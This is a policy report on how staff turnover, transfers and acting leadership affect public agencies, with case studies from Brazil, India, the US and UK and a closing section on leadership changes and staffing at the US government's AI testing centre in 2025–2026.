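Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, applied the same close-election method to health care in Brazilian municipalities, using records of all their employees. He focused on the weeks between an election and the day the winner takes office. Defeated governments dismissed temporary staff and hired more permanent civil servants, and health care delivery declined. These changes happened before the new mayor had made any appointments.

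Fewer temporary staff would explain some of the decline, but MIT's *In Brazil, a look at why health care declines around elections* reports another reason. A municipal health secretary told Toral that after a defeat, tenured officials "cross their arms because there's no manager to hold them accountable". These officials still know how to do their jobs, but nobody with authority is asking them to, which is closer to the problem of an empty leadership post than to forgetting.

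Toral's result complicates the schools study a little, because Akhtari and colleagues counted new teachers by comparing staff lists from the year before the election with lists from the year after. Their figure therefore combines turnover caused by the winner with any caused by a defeated mayor's dismissals before leaving office. The effect on pupils is real in either case, but the new party's replacement of staff may be only part of the cause. The remedy also depends on the cause. In *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office*, Toral proposes a shorter gap between election and handover. This would shorten the period in which nobody is in charge, but it would not prevent the loss of knowledge when people leave.

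### Indian officials who never stay long

Unlike public bodies that lose staff to industry, the Indian Administrative Service loses hardly anyone. Its fewer than 5,000 career officials run India's districts and ministries. State politicians can't dismiss them, demote them or change their pay, but they can transfer them, and do so constantly.

*Traveling Agents* (Iyer and Mani, 2012) followed the careers of 2,802 of these officers in 19 states between 1980 and 2004. In any given year, an officer had a 53% chance of starting a new post. The average stay was 16 months, although official bodies recommended three to five years. District Officers are responsible for everything from law and order to disaster relief in areas with a typical population of 1.5 million, but only 56% spent more than a year in the job. Short stays were also common under British rule. In 1936, two-thirds of District Officers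 had been in post for less than a year. Transfers are still frequent. The state of Rajasthan transferred 62 officers in June 2025 alone, according to CUTS International's *Governance Shuffle*.

When a state got a new chief minister, the head of its government, an officer's chance of being transferred that year rose by about five percentage points, with most of the extra transfers in the first four months. For District Officers, the increase was 13.8 points where none of the district's state legislators belonged to the chief minister's party, and 3.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, where all of them did. Iyer and Mani take this as evidence of political control, since a chief minister who only wanted to put the right people in the right jobs would have no reason to transfer more officers in districts represented by other parties.

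Changes of chief minister can't explain most of the transfers, though. States got a new chief minister about every three years, so five extra percentage points in those years add less than two points to the annual average of 53%. The study doesn't establish what caused the rest.

Its larger claim is that the prospect of transfer discourages some young officers from becoming experts. In Iyer and Mani's model, an officer can rise either through expertise or through loyalty to a party. Their example is an official deciding where to build seven schools. A loyalist puts all of them where the politician wants, while an expert puts them where they are most needed, which is only sometimes the same place. Suppose a loyalist produces 10 units of useful work, all of it where the politician wants it, and an expert produces 14, with 60% of it there. The politician counts 10 units from the loyalist and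 8.4 from the expert, and gives the loyalist the job, even though the public gets less. At that 60% share, the politician would prefer an expert only if the expert produced more than 16.7 units. Junior officers can see this, and those who would have to work hard to become experts don't bother.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, described in the previous section, officials hold back from learning a job because they may not be there to use what they learn. In the Indian model, officers who keep an important post only while their party is in power also have good reason to spend their time on the party instead of on learning the job.

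The careers in the data mostly fit the model. Officers who ranked in the top 20 of their entry class underwent more training, and a new chief minister raised their chance of transfer only about half as much as other officers'. Senior colleagues were also more likely to clear them for top jobs in Delhi. Yet over their careers they held important posts no more often than their lower-ranked classmates. In two northern states where Iyer and Mani could identify officers' castes, an officer was nearly seven percentage points more likely to hold an important post while the ruling party drew its support from that officer's caste, so loyalty, or at least affinity, evidently helps an officer's career. The data don't show how many more officers would have become experts if politicians had moved them less, so the underinvestment in skill remains a prediction of the model.

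Districts with more politically timed transfers did no worse on vaccination or on finishing road projects, but they did worse on poverty. Where the probability of such a transfer was 10 percentage points higher, poverty fell by 0.9 percentage points less between 1987 and 1999. Iyer and Mani call this suggestive at most, because something else, such as unstable local politics, might cause both the transfers and the poverty. The vaccination and road results are equally hard to interpret. Chief ministers may leave officers in place where a friendly legislator already monitors their work, in which case districts with and without transfers were never comparable.

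Politicians act as if the power to transfer officials is valuable. When the central government consulted the states on a two-year minimum posting for District Officers, eleven agreed and ten refused.

### When a purchasing manager dies

Purchasing offices' work is a little more like AI oversight. Their staff have to set technical requirements, judge competing companies' claims about themselves, and check that the winner delivers.

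The best offices get the hardest contracts, so comparing offices directly can hide the effect of competence. To get round this, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues studied deaths among relatively young, well-paid office staff. They measured competence by how federal employees rated the overall quality of their own unit's work in an annual survey covering 96 bureaus from 2010 to 2015. They then estimated how much the rating fell after these deaths and how much contract outcomes worsened. Dividing the second effect by the first gives an instrumental-variable estimate of how competence affects contracts.

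A one-standard-deviation increase in bureau competence cut delays by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and roughly halved the number of renegotiations. These effects were about ten times as large as those found in a simple comparison. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that overruns would fall by $2.6 billion a year if every bureau matched one of NASA's research centres, which ranks near the top. Cooperation among staff seemed to matter more than individual skill or incentives, although the researchers consider that finding tentative.

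These figures describe competence and don't measure the effect of a single departure. They also rest on the assumption that deaths affect contracts only by making the office less competent. If colleagues fell behind on paperwork for a few months because they were grieving, the method would wrongly attribute those delays to lower competence.

A second study, *Buyers' role in innovation procurement* (Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2021), looks more directly at departures. It examined 1,750 US research and development contracts from 2006 to 2012, most of them military, and counted the patents that each one produced. To measure the loss of managers, it used deaths among staff aged 45 or under who earned at least $50,000, because many of these people would be managers and few would have been expected to die. The researchers couldn't tell which of the people who died had been managers,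 or who had worked on a given contract.

A one-percentage-point increase in the share of such staff who died in the six months before an award led to 32.3% fewer patents per contract. Increases that large almost never happen, since the average share was 0.01% and the 99th percentile was 0.21%. One death in an office of average size, with about 930 such employees, comes to 0.11%, which by the same estimate would mean about 3.5% fewer patents. Even this figure is shaky, because most contracts produced no patents and the researchers had to add a tiny constant to every count to calculate percentage changes. They acknowledge that their choice of constant affects the size of the effect, though not its direction.

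Deaths did much more harm before the contract was awarded, when the office was still working out what to ask for and whom to trust with it, than afterwards, when the remaining job was to supervise the contractor. The harm was also greater in the Army and Air Force than in the Navy, which relies less on project managers with technical knowledge of their own. Deaths among staff who were unlikely to be managers had no effect, so grief probably does not explain the harm from the other deaths.

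Offices with better cooperation or higher skill ratings lost just as much as other offices when a manager died. This seems to conflict with the earlier study's reasoning that well-run offices have routines that help them cope with a sudden loss. One possible explanation is that research contracts depend more than ordinary ones on one particular person's understanding, which good routines can't replace.

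An official's death could do more or less damage than a resignation. Someone who dies gives no notice and writes no handover note, so a resignation with three months' warning ought to do less damage. But the people who resign are often those with the best offers, and they may take colleagues with them. Decarolis and colleagues used deaths because the effects of ordinary departures are too hard to separate from those of other causes.

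### Movement inside the British civil service

In Britain, relatively few officials leave government and many change jobs within it. About 9% of staff leave the civil service in a year, but one in four left the Cabinet Office in 2017–18 and more than a fifth left the housing ministry, according to *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table* (Johnstone, 2019). The department set up to manage Britain's exit from the European Union lost 40% of its staff in a year (Johnstone, 2020, *40% of DExEU staff leave in a year*). Ten senior officials responsible for Brexit changed jobs in 2018–19, when preparations were at their height.

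The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates in *Moving on* (2019) that excessive turnover costs up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That sum covers only the costs that are easy to price, and the think tank considers the indirect costs larger. It cites Universal Credit, the troubled merger of several welfare benefits into one, as a project that suffered from repeated changes of leader. A summary by the Institute of Public Administration (2019) describes a system for paying farm subsidies that had four people in charge within three years, each with their own priorities.

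Such cases show how turnover can do harm, but not how often it does. Troubled projects change leaders partly because they are in trouble, and nobody knows how the farm payments would have gone under one leader. The £74 million estimate covers the cost of replacing people and doesn't measure how much worse the government's work became.

A team can lose knowledge quickly even when nobody leaves government. Sasse (2019) writes in *First degree churn* that the Treasury team overseeing welfare spending turned over almost entirely in under three years. If "almost entirely" means nine people in ten, and everyone was equally likely to go, more than half the team must have left each year.

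### The Treasury and the financial crisis

The Treasury is also the best-known British example of an overseer caught unprepared. In 2012 it published a review of how it had managed its response to the banking crisis of 2007–09. Sharon White, a senior official, led the work, and her team consulted more than 150 people from over 50 organisations. The review covered staffing, structure and management, but not whether the policy decisions had been right (HM Treasury, 2012).

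When the crisis broke, the Treasury had three people working on financial stability. It later raised the number to 30, but Mortgage Solutions (2012) quotes a senior official who thought it should have been 100. The average age of staff was 32, and many were inexperienced. Turnover had reached 38% in 2008, according to a newspaper report reproduced on the blog G20 News (2012). White concluded that the Treasury needed deeper expertise and might have to give experienced people stronger reasons to stay. This would mean dealing with "high turnover and low pay relative to the rest of the public sector" (her report, quoted in Civil Service World's *Staff key to Treasury crisis response*, 2012).

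Turnover doesn't fully explain why the Treasury was unprepared for the banking crisis, since its team of three would have been just as small if nobody had ever left. City AM's *Treasury* reports a more basic reason. Officials knew before the crisis that they had no good way to deal with a failing bank, but didn't pursue the matter vigorously because they thought serious instability unlikely. Veterans of an earlier banking crisis might have argued harder for a solution, or they might have shared the general confidence. Turnover probably made the response slower and clumsier once the crisis had begun, when three people had to train 27 others while banks were failing.

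Turnover was still a problem after the review. In February 2013, alongside its report on the Treasury's accounts, a UK Parliament committee warned that high turnover, combined with planned staff cuts, threatened the Treasury's ability to control the risks it was managing for taxpayers. Taxpayers then had about £119 billion in cash tied up in support for banks.

### From services to oversight

None of these studies measures how turnover affects a regulator's decisions. Researchers can use exam results to track a school's performance and missed deadlines to track a contract's. A regulator's performance is harder to measure because its best work is preventing accidents, which leaves little to observe, and its mistakes may go unnoticed for years.

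The UK Treasury's spending teams are the closest parallel to AI testers, because they question what other departments say about their own plans, much as testers question what companies say about their own models. The government's *Science Review of HMT*, an assessment of how the Treasury used evidence around 2013, found these teams bright and motivated but relatively inexperienced in the subjects they covered. Junior staff had to stay in a post for only 18 months to two and a half years. They arrived without specialist knowledge, had to learn a lot quickly, and then moved on. As a result, the teams relied heavily on the departments to get their own analysis right.

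The Treasury had a long tradition of deliberately moving clever young people around to bring fresh thinking, which is also part of the logic of planned rotation. Several outsiders told the reviewers that this had gone too far, and that an official needs to know something about a subject to challenge a department credibly. The reviewers also found that the work to improve one of the Treasury's economic models depended on a single time-limited post, due to end in October 2013, and warned that the department could lose its lead if the work ended with the post. This evidence comes from interviews and doesn't measure how many bad proposals got through. But it describes a way turnover can damage oversight that the studies of schools and contracts can't detect, in which overseers who don't know the subject come to depend on the body they are supposed to check.

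The measured effects give some confidence that turnover would also harm an AI testing body's performance, but they are not a reliable guide to how much. The Brazilian figures combine the effects of lost experience and political favours, so a body that replaces one good engineer with another should suffer less. But a small testing body could suffer more than a school that loses its headmaster, because the school still has teachers who know how to teach, while the testing body may lose the only person who can run a test.

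Timing probably matters in AI testing too, as it did in the research contracts. A testing team decides early on which abilities to look for, what would count as a worrying result and what access to request from the company. Losing an experienced person then is likely to do more harm than losing them once the tests are running, although nobody has checked this for AI.

An election seems to harm a public service only if the winners can replace the people who provide it. In Brazil, schools that the mayor didn't control were unaffected when the mayor's party changed. Akhtari and colleagues mention a similar result from the United States, where Ferreira and Gyourko (2009) found that a change in the mayor's party made no difference to crime rates. The expected harm to a testing body from a change of government therefore depends on how many of its staff the new ministers can remove or reassign.

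Even serious damage from staff departures would be hard to detect in an AI testing body's own record. Suppose a body evaluates 30 models a year and gets 10% of the results badly wrong, and losing a key specialist raises that to 15%. The expected number of bad results rises from 3 to 4.5, but chance alone changes the total by one or two in an ordinary year. Researchers could detect the effect on Brazilian schools because thousands of towns held elections on the same day and every pupil sat the same exam. An AI testing body has no such comparison group, and it may not learn for years which of its 30 results were wrong.

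## What happens when senior posts are empty or held by acting heads?

When the head of an agency leaves, a deputy or another official usually takes over as acting head, often with the same legal powers, and routine work carries on. But colleagues, politicians and companies expect an acting head to leave within months, which makes it hard to start long projects or win support for them. In US surveys, senior officials gave lower ratings to agencies that had gone for years without a permanent head, although the vacancies may not have caused all the difference.

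### Who may act, and for how long

In the United States, the Vacancies Act of 1998 is the main law for vacancies in jobs that require nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. As *Actings* (O'Connell 2020) explains, the deputy takes over by default. The president can instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for another job, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

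An acting official can normally serve for 210 days, or 300 if the job is vacant when a new president takes office. Nominating someone for the job extends the time, and a failed nomination starts another 210 days. This can happen twice. O'Connell works through a case in which an acting official lawfully stays for more than two and a half years.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2020), official acts by someone who breaks these rules have "no force or effect". But that applies only to duties the law reserves for the office-holder, and an agency can delegate most others to anyone suitable. Nancy Berryhill stayed on as acting head of the Social Security Administration for months after her time limit expired. When a congressional watchdog objected, she gave up the title and kept doing the same work as a deputy commissioner.

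Between January 1981 and January 2020, US cabinet departments had 171 confirmed secretaries and 147 acting ones. Most of the acting secretaries served only briefly. Acting secretaries were in charge for less than 3% of the days under George W. Bush and Obama, about 10% in Trump's first term and over 7% under Biden, according to an update by O'Connell (2025). Vacancies are more common below cabinet level. At any given time, about a fifth of all Senate-confirmed agency posts have lacked a confirmed holder.

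The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has had a succession of heads. The Act's time limits don't apply to the centre because its director doesn't need Senate confirmation.

### Why acting heads avoid long projects

Kathleen McGettigan, a career official, was acting head of the US government's personnel office from January to June 2021. The office had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims, which staff processed by hand. Automating the work would have taken years and the cooperation of hundreds of other agencies. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) uses her case to explain why an acting head would leave such a problem alone. She couldn't have finished the job, and her staff knew that the next director might drop it. Congress and the unions also had good reason to wait and see what that director wanted.

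Acting heads also have less influence over their staff, because they may leave before they can reward good work or deal with bad work. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) reports that acting agency heads in the first Trump administration served for 10 or 11 months on average, compared with 21 or 22 for confirmed heads.

An acting head of an AI testing body could probably approve next week's tests under an existing agreement. Starting a two-year research programme would be harder, and so would persuading a company to spend months building a secure way for testers to examine its model's internal workings. The company might reasonably ask whether the next head would still want it.

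Acting heads can get too much of the blame for an agency's problems, however. The US agency that regulates firearms has had mostly acting leaders for two decades, and its number of agents hasn't grown since 1986. A former agent said that no acting leader "had the clout to argue for" more agents. But the agency had already gone more than a decade without growing its number of agents when the run of acting leaders began.

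### Do agencies without permanent heads perform worse?

Piper and Lewis tested this with a 2020 survey that asked US federal executives to rate how well their own agency carried out its mission, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 5 ("very effective"). Of the 16,232 people they approached, 1,485 completed the survey. They averaged the answers for each agency with at least five respondents, which gave scores for 77 agencies, ranging from 2.79 to 4.88. They also counted the months each agency had spent without a confirmed head since Trump took office in January 2017. The average was 17 months out of about 41.

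Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. For an agency with no confirmed head for the whole period, the gap was 0.25 to 0.46 points, or between half and nearly all of the standard deviation across agencies (0.49). Piper and Lewis emphasise the larger figure. The smaller one comes from a comparison that does not adjust for other differences between agencies, and it could be due to chance.

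The number of leadership changes made no detectable difference. Vacancy and turnover often don't go together. Four people ran the Department of Veterans Affairs during Trump's first term, but it lacked a confirmed head for only about four months. The workplace safety agency had one acting leader and no confirmed head over the same term.

Executives in agencies with longer vacancies were less satisfied with their agency and less likely to say that it was investing in its future. They also reported that political appointees and congressional committees put less effort into getting the agency what it needed. Their agencies' sense of urgency was not measurably lower. This fits the idea that acting heads keep current work going while longer projects wait.

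The survey can't establish that vacancies caused the low ratings, because good candidates may avoid a troubled agency. Piper and Lewis adjusted for how outsiders had rated each agency's workforce in 2014, and the result held. But an unmeasured factor, perhaps a bad reputation in Congress, could still make the result statistically indistinguishable from zero. By their calculation, the factor would need to explain only a little over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and ratings.

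People may also be poor judges of their own agencies, so Richardson and colleagues used ratings from executives elsewhere in government who worked closely with the agency. They again found lower ratings where there were more vacancies, and differences between Republican and Democratic respondents didn't explain the result. This second survey only partly solves the problem, since outsiders may rate an agency lower partly because they know it has no permanent head.

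How far these findings apply to AI bodies depends on why vacancies do harm. One possible reason is that an acting head lacks the backing of both the president and the Senate that a confirmed head has. This shouldn't apply to AISI, whose director doesn't need anything like Senate confirmation. Another possible reason is the expectation of a short stay, which should apply because AISI's interim director faces it too. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these two factors, and O'Connell lists this as an open question.

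### Who leaves after an election

An agency can cope better with a vacancy if it has experienced deputies, but some of them may leave when the head does. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) found that most career staff stayed when the president changed. The main exception was senior career officials in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. In some agencies, political factors raised turnover among these officials by 30.9% during an administration's first three years. If 10 in 100 would normally have left in a year, that increase would make it about 13. The study used records of 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*.

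Vacancies may also keep some people in government. Bolton and colleagues found suggestive evidence that, after an election, lower-level executives stayed longer in the hope of promotion when posts above them were empty.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*. They found clear political cycles among appointees but none in the civil service. The two results may be compatible, because a rise confined to senior staff in a few agencies could disappear in an average for the whole civil service. For a small testing body, though, three extra departures per hundred senior officials is a tiny number, and it matters much more whether the one person who could stand in for the head leaves.

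### Leaving posts empty on purpose

Kinane (2021), in *Control without Confirmation*, argues that presidents often leave posts vacant on purpose, rather than by accident or because the Senate is slow. Her data cover 15 departments from 1977 to 2016. In her theory, a president who wants an agency to do less can leave an important post empty, while one who wants it to do more can install an interim official and avoid a fight in the Senate.

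Presidents have chosen to leave Senate-confirmed posts unfilled for different reasons. Early in his first term, Trump said of such jobs that "in many cases, we don't want to fill" them. In 2015, Obama chose not to nominate a new head for the firearms agency. Its deputy director carried on the administration's gun policies, first as acting director and then without the title, and the White House avoided a bitter confirmation hearing.

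The pattern across departments is less clear. Before the 1998 Act, interim officials were more common in important posts when presidents wanted to expand an agency's work, and empty posts were more common when they wanted to shrink it, but O'Connell notes that this did not hold afterward. Nearly 40% of the vacancies that agencies reported to the congressional watchdog between 1996 and 2016 never led to a nomination, according to the USC Bedrosian Center. Presidents surely chose not to nominate anyone for some of those posts, but they may also fail to do so because no good candidate wants the job or other appointments come first.

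A president may leave a post empty so that an agency will do less, in which case lower output is what the president wanted. Piper and Lewis therefore looked separately at agencies responsible for Trump's own priorities, which he had little reason to weaken. They found similar results, so deliberate neglect is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Piper's dissertation, *Strategy and Consequences of the "Broken" Appointments Process*, found that agencies without confirmed heads were less responsive to a new administration's goals, so empty posts can also frustrate a president who wants change.

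### When acting heads do well

A career deputy who becomes acting head often knows the agency far better than the political appointee who eventually replaces them. Most of the 19 former acting officials whom O'Connell interviewed said they hadn't hesitated to use their powers. In a survey of inspectors general, who audit US agencies from within, all but one of the acting ones said their temporary status didn't affect their office's ability to plan and carry out its work. About a quarter of their staff, however, saw a negative effect.

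Acting heads can also make large decisions quickly. Andrew Wheeler, as acting head of the Environmental Protection Agency, moved within weeks to halt two of his predecessor's major efforts. This is consistent with the argument about long projects, because stopping something takes less time than building it.

Piper and Lewis cite earlier research in which programmes run by career officials did better than comparable ones run by political appointees. Those career managers held their jobs permanently, so the research isn't evidence for acting heads, but it does suggest that an agency benefits from experience at the top. Piper and Lewis accept that a permanent career official might do better than a confirmed appointee. A testing body might likewise be better off under a deputy who has run evaluations for three years than under an outsider with ministerial backing and no technical knowledge, though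 the deputy would probably achieve more with a permanent appointment.

Some of the disadvantage may fade with time. Richardson and colleagues suggest that if a vacancy lasts long enough, staff and outsiders may start to treat the acting head as the real one, and the acting head may then take on harder problems.

### Empty posts below the top

An empty top post mainly delays decisions about the work, and a government can transfer a director's powers to a deputy in a day. Specialist vacancies tend to slow the work itself, because a skill such as a biologist's can't be transferred to whoever is available.

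Suppose a testing body has three biologists who can together review 12 models a year, which is as many as companies send. If one leaves and the post stays empty for six months, the other two complete four reviews instead of six. Once a fully trained replacement arrives, the team can again do 12 a year, but it stays two reviews behind unless it works faster or skips some of the work.

O'Connell's 2025 review excludes posts that don't need Senate confirmation, but calls for more research on vacancies in them. The documented cases mostly concern managers and board members. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Federal Emergency Management Agency was waiting for appointees to run policy and relations with other levels of government. Career staff stopped and started work while they waited, which slowed progress on a national plan for catastrophic storms.

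A single vacancy can stop a commission from enforcing the law. The US Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to act, and a resignation in August 2019 left it with three. Commissions of this kind generally can't use acting members. Without a fourth member, it couldn't start audits, make rules or fine anyone for breaking campaign finance law, no matter how many investigators it employed. By November, its backlog of enforcement cases was growing.

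A rule halted the election commission, and everyone could see that it had stopped. No such rule halts a testing body that loses its only biologist. It may drop the biological tests from its next evaluation, or give them to a colleague who can run the software but can't tell whether the AI model's answers are dangerous. The published report might look much the same as the last one.

### What to look for in an agency without a permanent head

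Under an acting head, the first decisions to stop are likely to be those that commit the agency beyond that person's expected stay. In an AI testing body, these include new agreements with developers, multi-year research, senior hiring and changes to what counts as a worrying result. One can check when the body last made each kind of decision and whether that was before the permanent head left. A long gap may mean only that nothing was due, so it helps to compare it with the body's earlier pace.

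Routine testing and publication can continue for months under plans that the previous head approved, so new reports are weak evidence that an oversight body is working well without a permanent head. It is stronger evidence if the body starts work on a risk it hasn't tested for, or asks a company for access that the company doesn't already provide.

When a senior post is empty or has an acting head, the name on the agency's website may not show who is making the decisions. At the Social Security Administration, the acting head lost that title but stayed in charge. In other agencies, decisions may move up to a minister's office. Signatures on new agreements and written delegations of authority, where the agency publishes them, are better guides. When testing is voluntary, some decisions may also pass to the companies. If nobody at the agency feels able to insist on a particular test, the developer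 in effect chooses which tests its own model undergoes.

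## How has turnover affected the US government's AI testing centre?

Three people have headed the US centre since April 2026, one for only four days, but its specialists kept testing models. Most of the visible harm to the centre has come from a small budget, a lack of legal authority and orders from the White House. Turnover could soon cause more damage, because some staff have left and none of the centre's six teams was hiring in September 2026.

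### The founding team and the 2025 job cuts

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute. By April 2024 its leadership team had seven members, including Kelly, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Among the others were Rob Reich, the Stanford philosopher, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became head of AI safety.

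Reich left in January 2025. Kelly announced her departure in early February, about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, and later joined the AI company Anthropic. NIST's own director had left at the start of the year, so neither the institute nor its parent agency had a permanent head (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). NIST then had an acting director until mid-2026, according to the standards organisation ANSI (2026).

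The institute also risked losing nearly everyone else. On the new administration's first day, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees. The institute was so new that virtually all its staff were on probation, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an article in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 of its roughly 3,400 employees (about 15%), and that this would gut the institute. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported the same day that some employees had already received verbal notice but officials had not settled the final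 number.

On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 people, about one in seven of the number planned. None of the 73 were technical staff, and 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, according to Axios (2025). There is no separate figure for the institute, but it cannot have lost any scientists or engineers in this round, and can have lost at most 31 other employees. Hyperdimensional also concluded that the threat to the institute had not materialised.

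The threat of dismissal may still have done some harm. Engineers who spent February expecting to lose their jobs had good reason to consider other offers. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) expected specialists who were considering government work to reconsider. Staff who kept their jobs may also have seen less point in learning the institute's own methods, as Gailmard and Patty's model would predict. But there are no public figures for how many people resigned or turned down offers because of the threat.

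The centre was trying to grow again by late 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join through federal hiring, guest research posts and other routes.

### A new name and a four-day director

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Many expected the institute to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios, but it continued to test models. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that, early in the administration, its staff worked informally with OpenAI and Anthropic to look for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping to build weapons.

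In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

The Washington Post reported that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The Post cited anonymous sources, according to Slashdot's summary, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

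*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In this version, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead.

The two accounts differ mainly over who made the decision. Most people are still onboarding in their first week of a government job, and the department gave no reason for the removal, so it didn't deny that Anthropic was the reason. The Post's explanation fits the politics of that month but may be incomplete. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that unnamed officials also complained that nobody had told them about the appointment, so they might have objected to another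 surprise candidate too. Transformer attributes the removal only partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

Burns can't have learned much about the centre in four days, so it lost almost no institutional memory when he left. But it lost his recent experience of how two leading developers build and test their models. His removal also gave other researchers at those companies a reason to doubt that a job offer from the department would last. This doubt may do the centre more harm, but nobody has measured its effect.

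### Fall's three months and Raman's two jobs

Fall was an experienced science administrator who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. On 20 July 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months at the centre. It gave Johnson no further details. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always intended to be temporary. In its April statement, the department had called him the next director without saying the appointment was temporary.

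If Fall's staff knew he was temporary, they had the same reasons to put off long projects as under an acting head. If they didn't know, they lost a director without warning. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August that press reports indicated the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked for the justification in each case (Khanna, 2026). The news reports of Fall's exit describe a resignation, so the claim is much better supported for Burns.

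Arvind Raman then became acting head. He had become director of NIST only on 30 June, and it was his first federal job after a career as an engineering professor and dean. The department said in July that it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the department appears to have announced nobody since. By early December the post had been vacant for four and a half months, longer than Fall had held it.

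Raman is the permanent director of the parent agency, so he can sign documents with a confidence that some acting heads lack. But he has to run both the centre and the rest of NIST, which has some 3,000 other employees. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as reporting directly to the NIST director, so Raman now in effect reports to himself. The centre has no leader whose only job is to plan its work, defend its budget and persuade its best people to stay.

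### The specialists kept testing

In May 2026 the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This suggests that the change of government, the job scare and the first renaming did not stop the work, though the total doesn't measure how thorough the tests were or how many of the same people worked on them throughout. The testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came less than two weeks after Burns's removal, so the upheaval evidently didn't deter those companies.

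The directorship changed hands in July. On 8 July the centre finished assessing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released three weeks earlier. CAISI (2026) judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, and its hacking abilities similar to those of a February model from Anthropic. Such comparisons rely on institutional memory, because the testers needed results for the older models and had to know enough about how colleagues had produced those results to trust them in a comparison with the new ones.

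Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, four days before the department confirmed Fall's resignation. The centre and its British counterpart still jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that month, which found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The British side may deserve part of the credit, but the centre's testers could clearly keep working through a change of director.

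### Is Paul Christiano still there?

Christiano is the best-known specialist to have stayed through both administrations. Transformer still called him head of AI safety in July 2026, but he describes himself as a technical adviser in his profile for MATS, a research training programme (*Paul Christiano*).

By September he had also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In its announcement, the foundation describes him as a senior technical adviser at the centre, so he had not left. The foundation also says he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

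A count of departures would therefore show no loss, even though the centre can no longer draw on much of what he knows. He has worked on evaluating frontier models there since 2024 and presumably remembers why colleagues built many of the tests as they did. If the recusal is as broad as its wording suggests, a new tester who finds a strange result during an evaluation can't ask him about it. He may still be able to advise on research methods that don't concern a particular model.

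The recusal is sensible, since someone who helps oversee one developer shouldn't judge its models or its competitors' models for the government, but it hampers a small body more than it would a large one.

### Departures without replacements

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had "experienced departures", but did not say how many, and there appears to be no public figure for its turnover rate. As of 30 September 2026, none of the six teams listed on its careers page was hiring. The teams cover the security of AI agents, tests in real-world settings, chemistry and biology, cyber, general assessment of frontier models, and partnerships.

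The page doesn't explain the pause in hiring. It seems unlikely that the teams were full, given the departures under way and the long list of duties. Some new people may still have arrived during the pause, since the team that runs real-world tests took part in a fellowship programme for researchers.

Suppose the centre has 30 staff, five in each team, and loses 20% of them a year without replacing anyone. After two years, 19 people remain, or about three per team. All 19 have at least two years' experience, so the centre would appear to have improved by the measure in the second section of this report. But a team of three may have only one biologist or one person who can repair the testing software, so the centre may be able to do less even though the average experience of its staff has risen.

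The lack of a permanent director may explain the pause, because acting heads often leave senior hiring to their successors. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the centre was inviting applications in late 2025, when NIST itself had only an acting director. A shortage of money is at least as likely a reason.

### How much money does the centre have?

Press reports give the centre's annual budget as either $10 million or about $15 million. Both figures are right, but the larger one includes part of a loan. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million for the centre. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. Transformer adds half the loan to the year's appropriation to get about $15 million.

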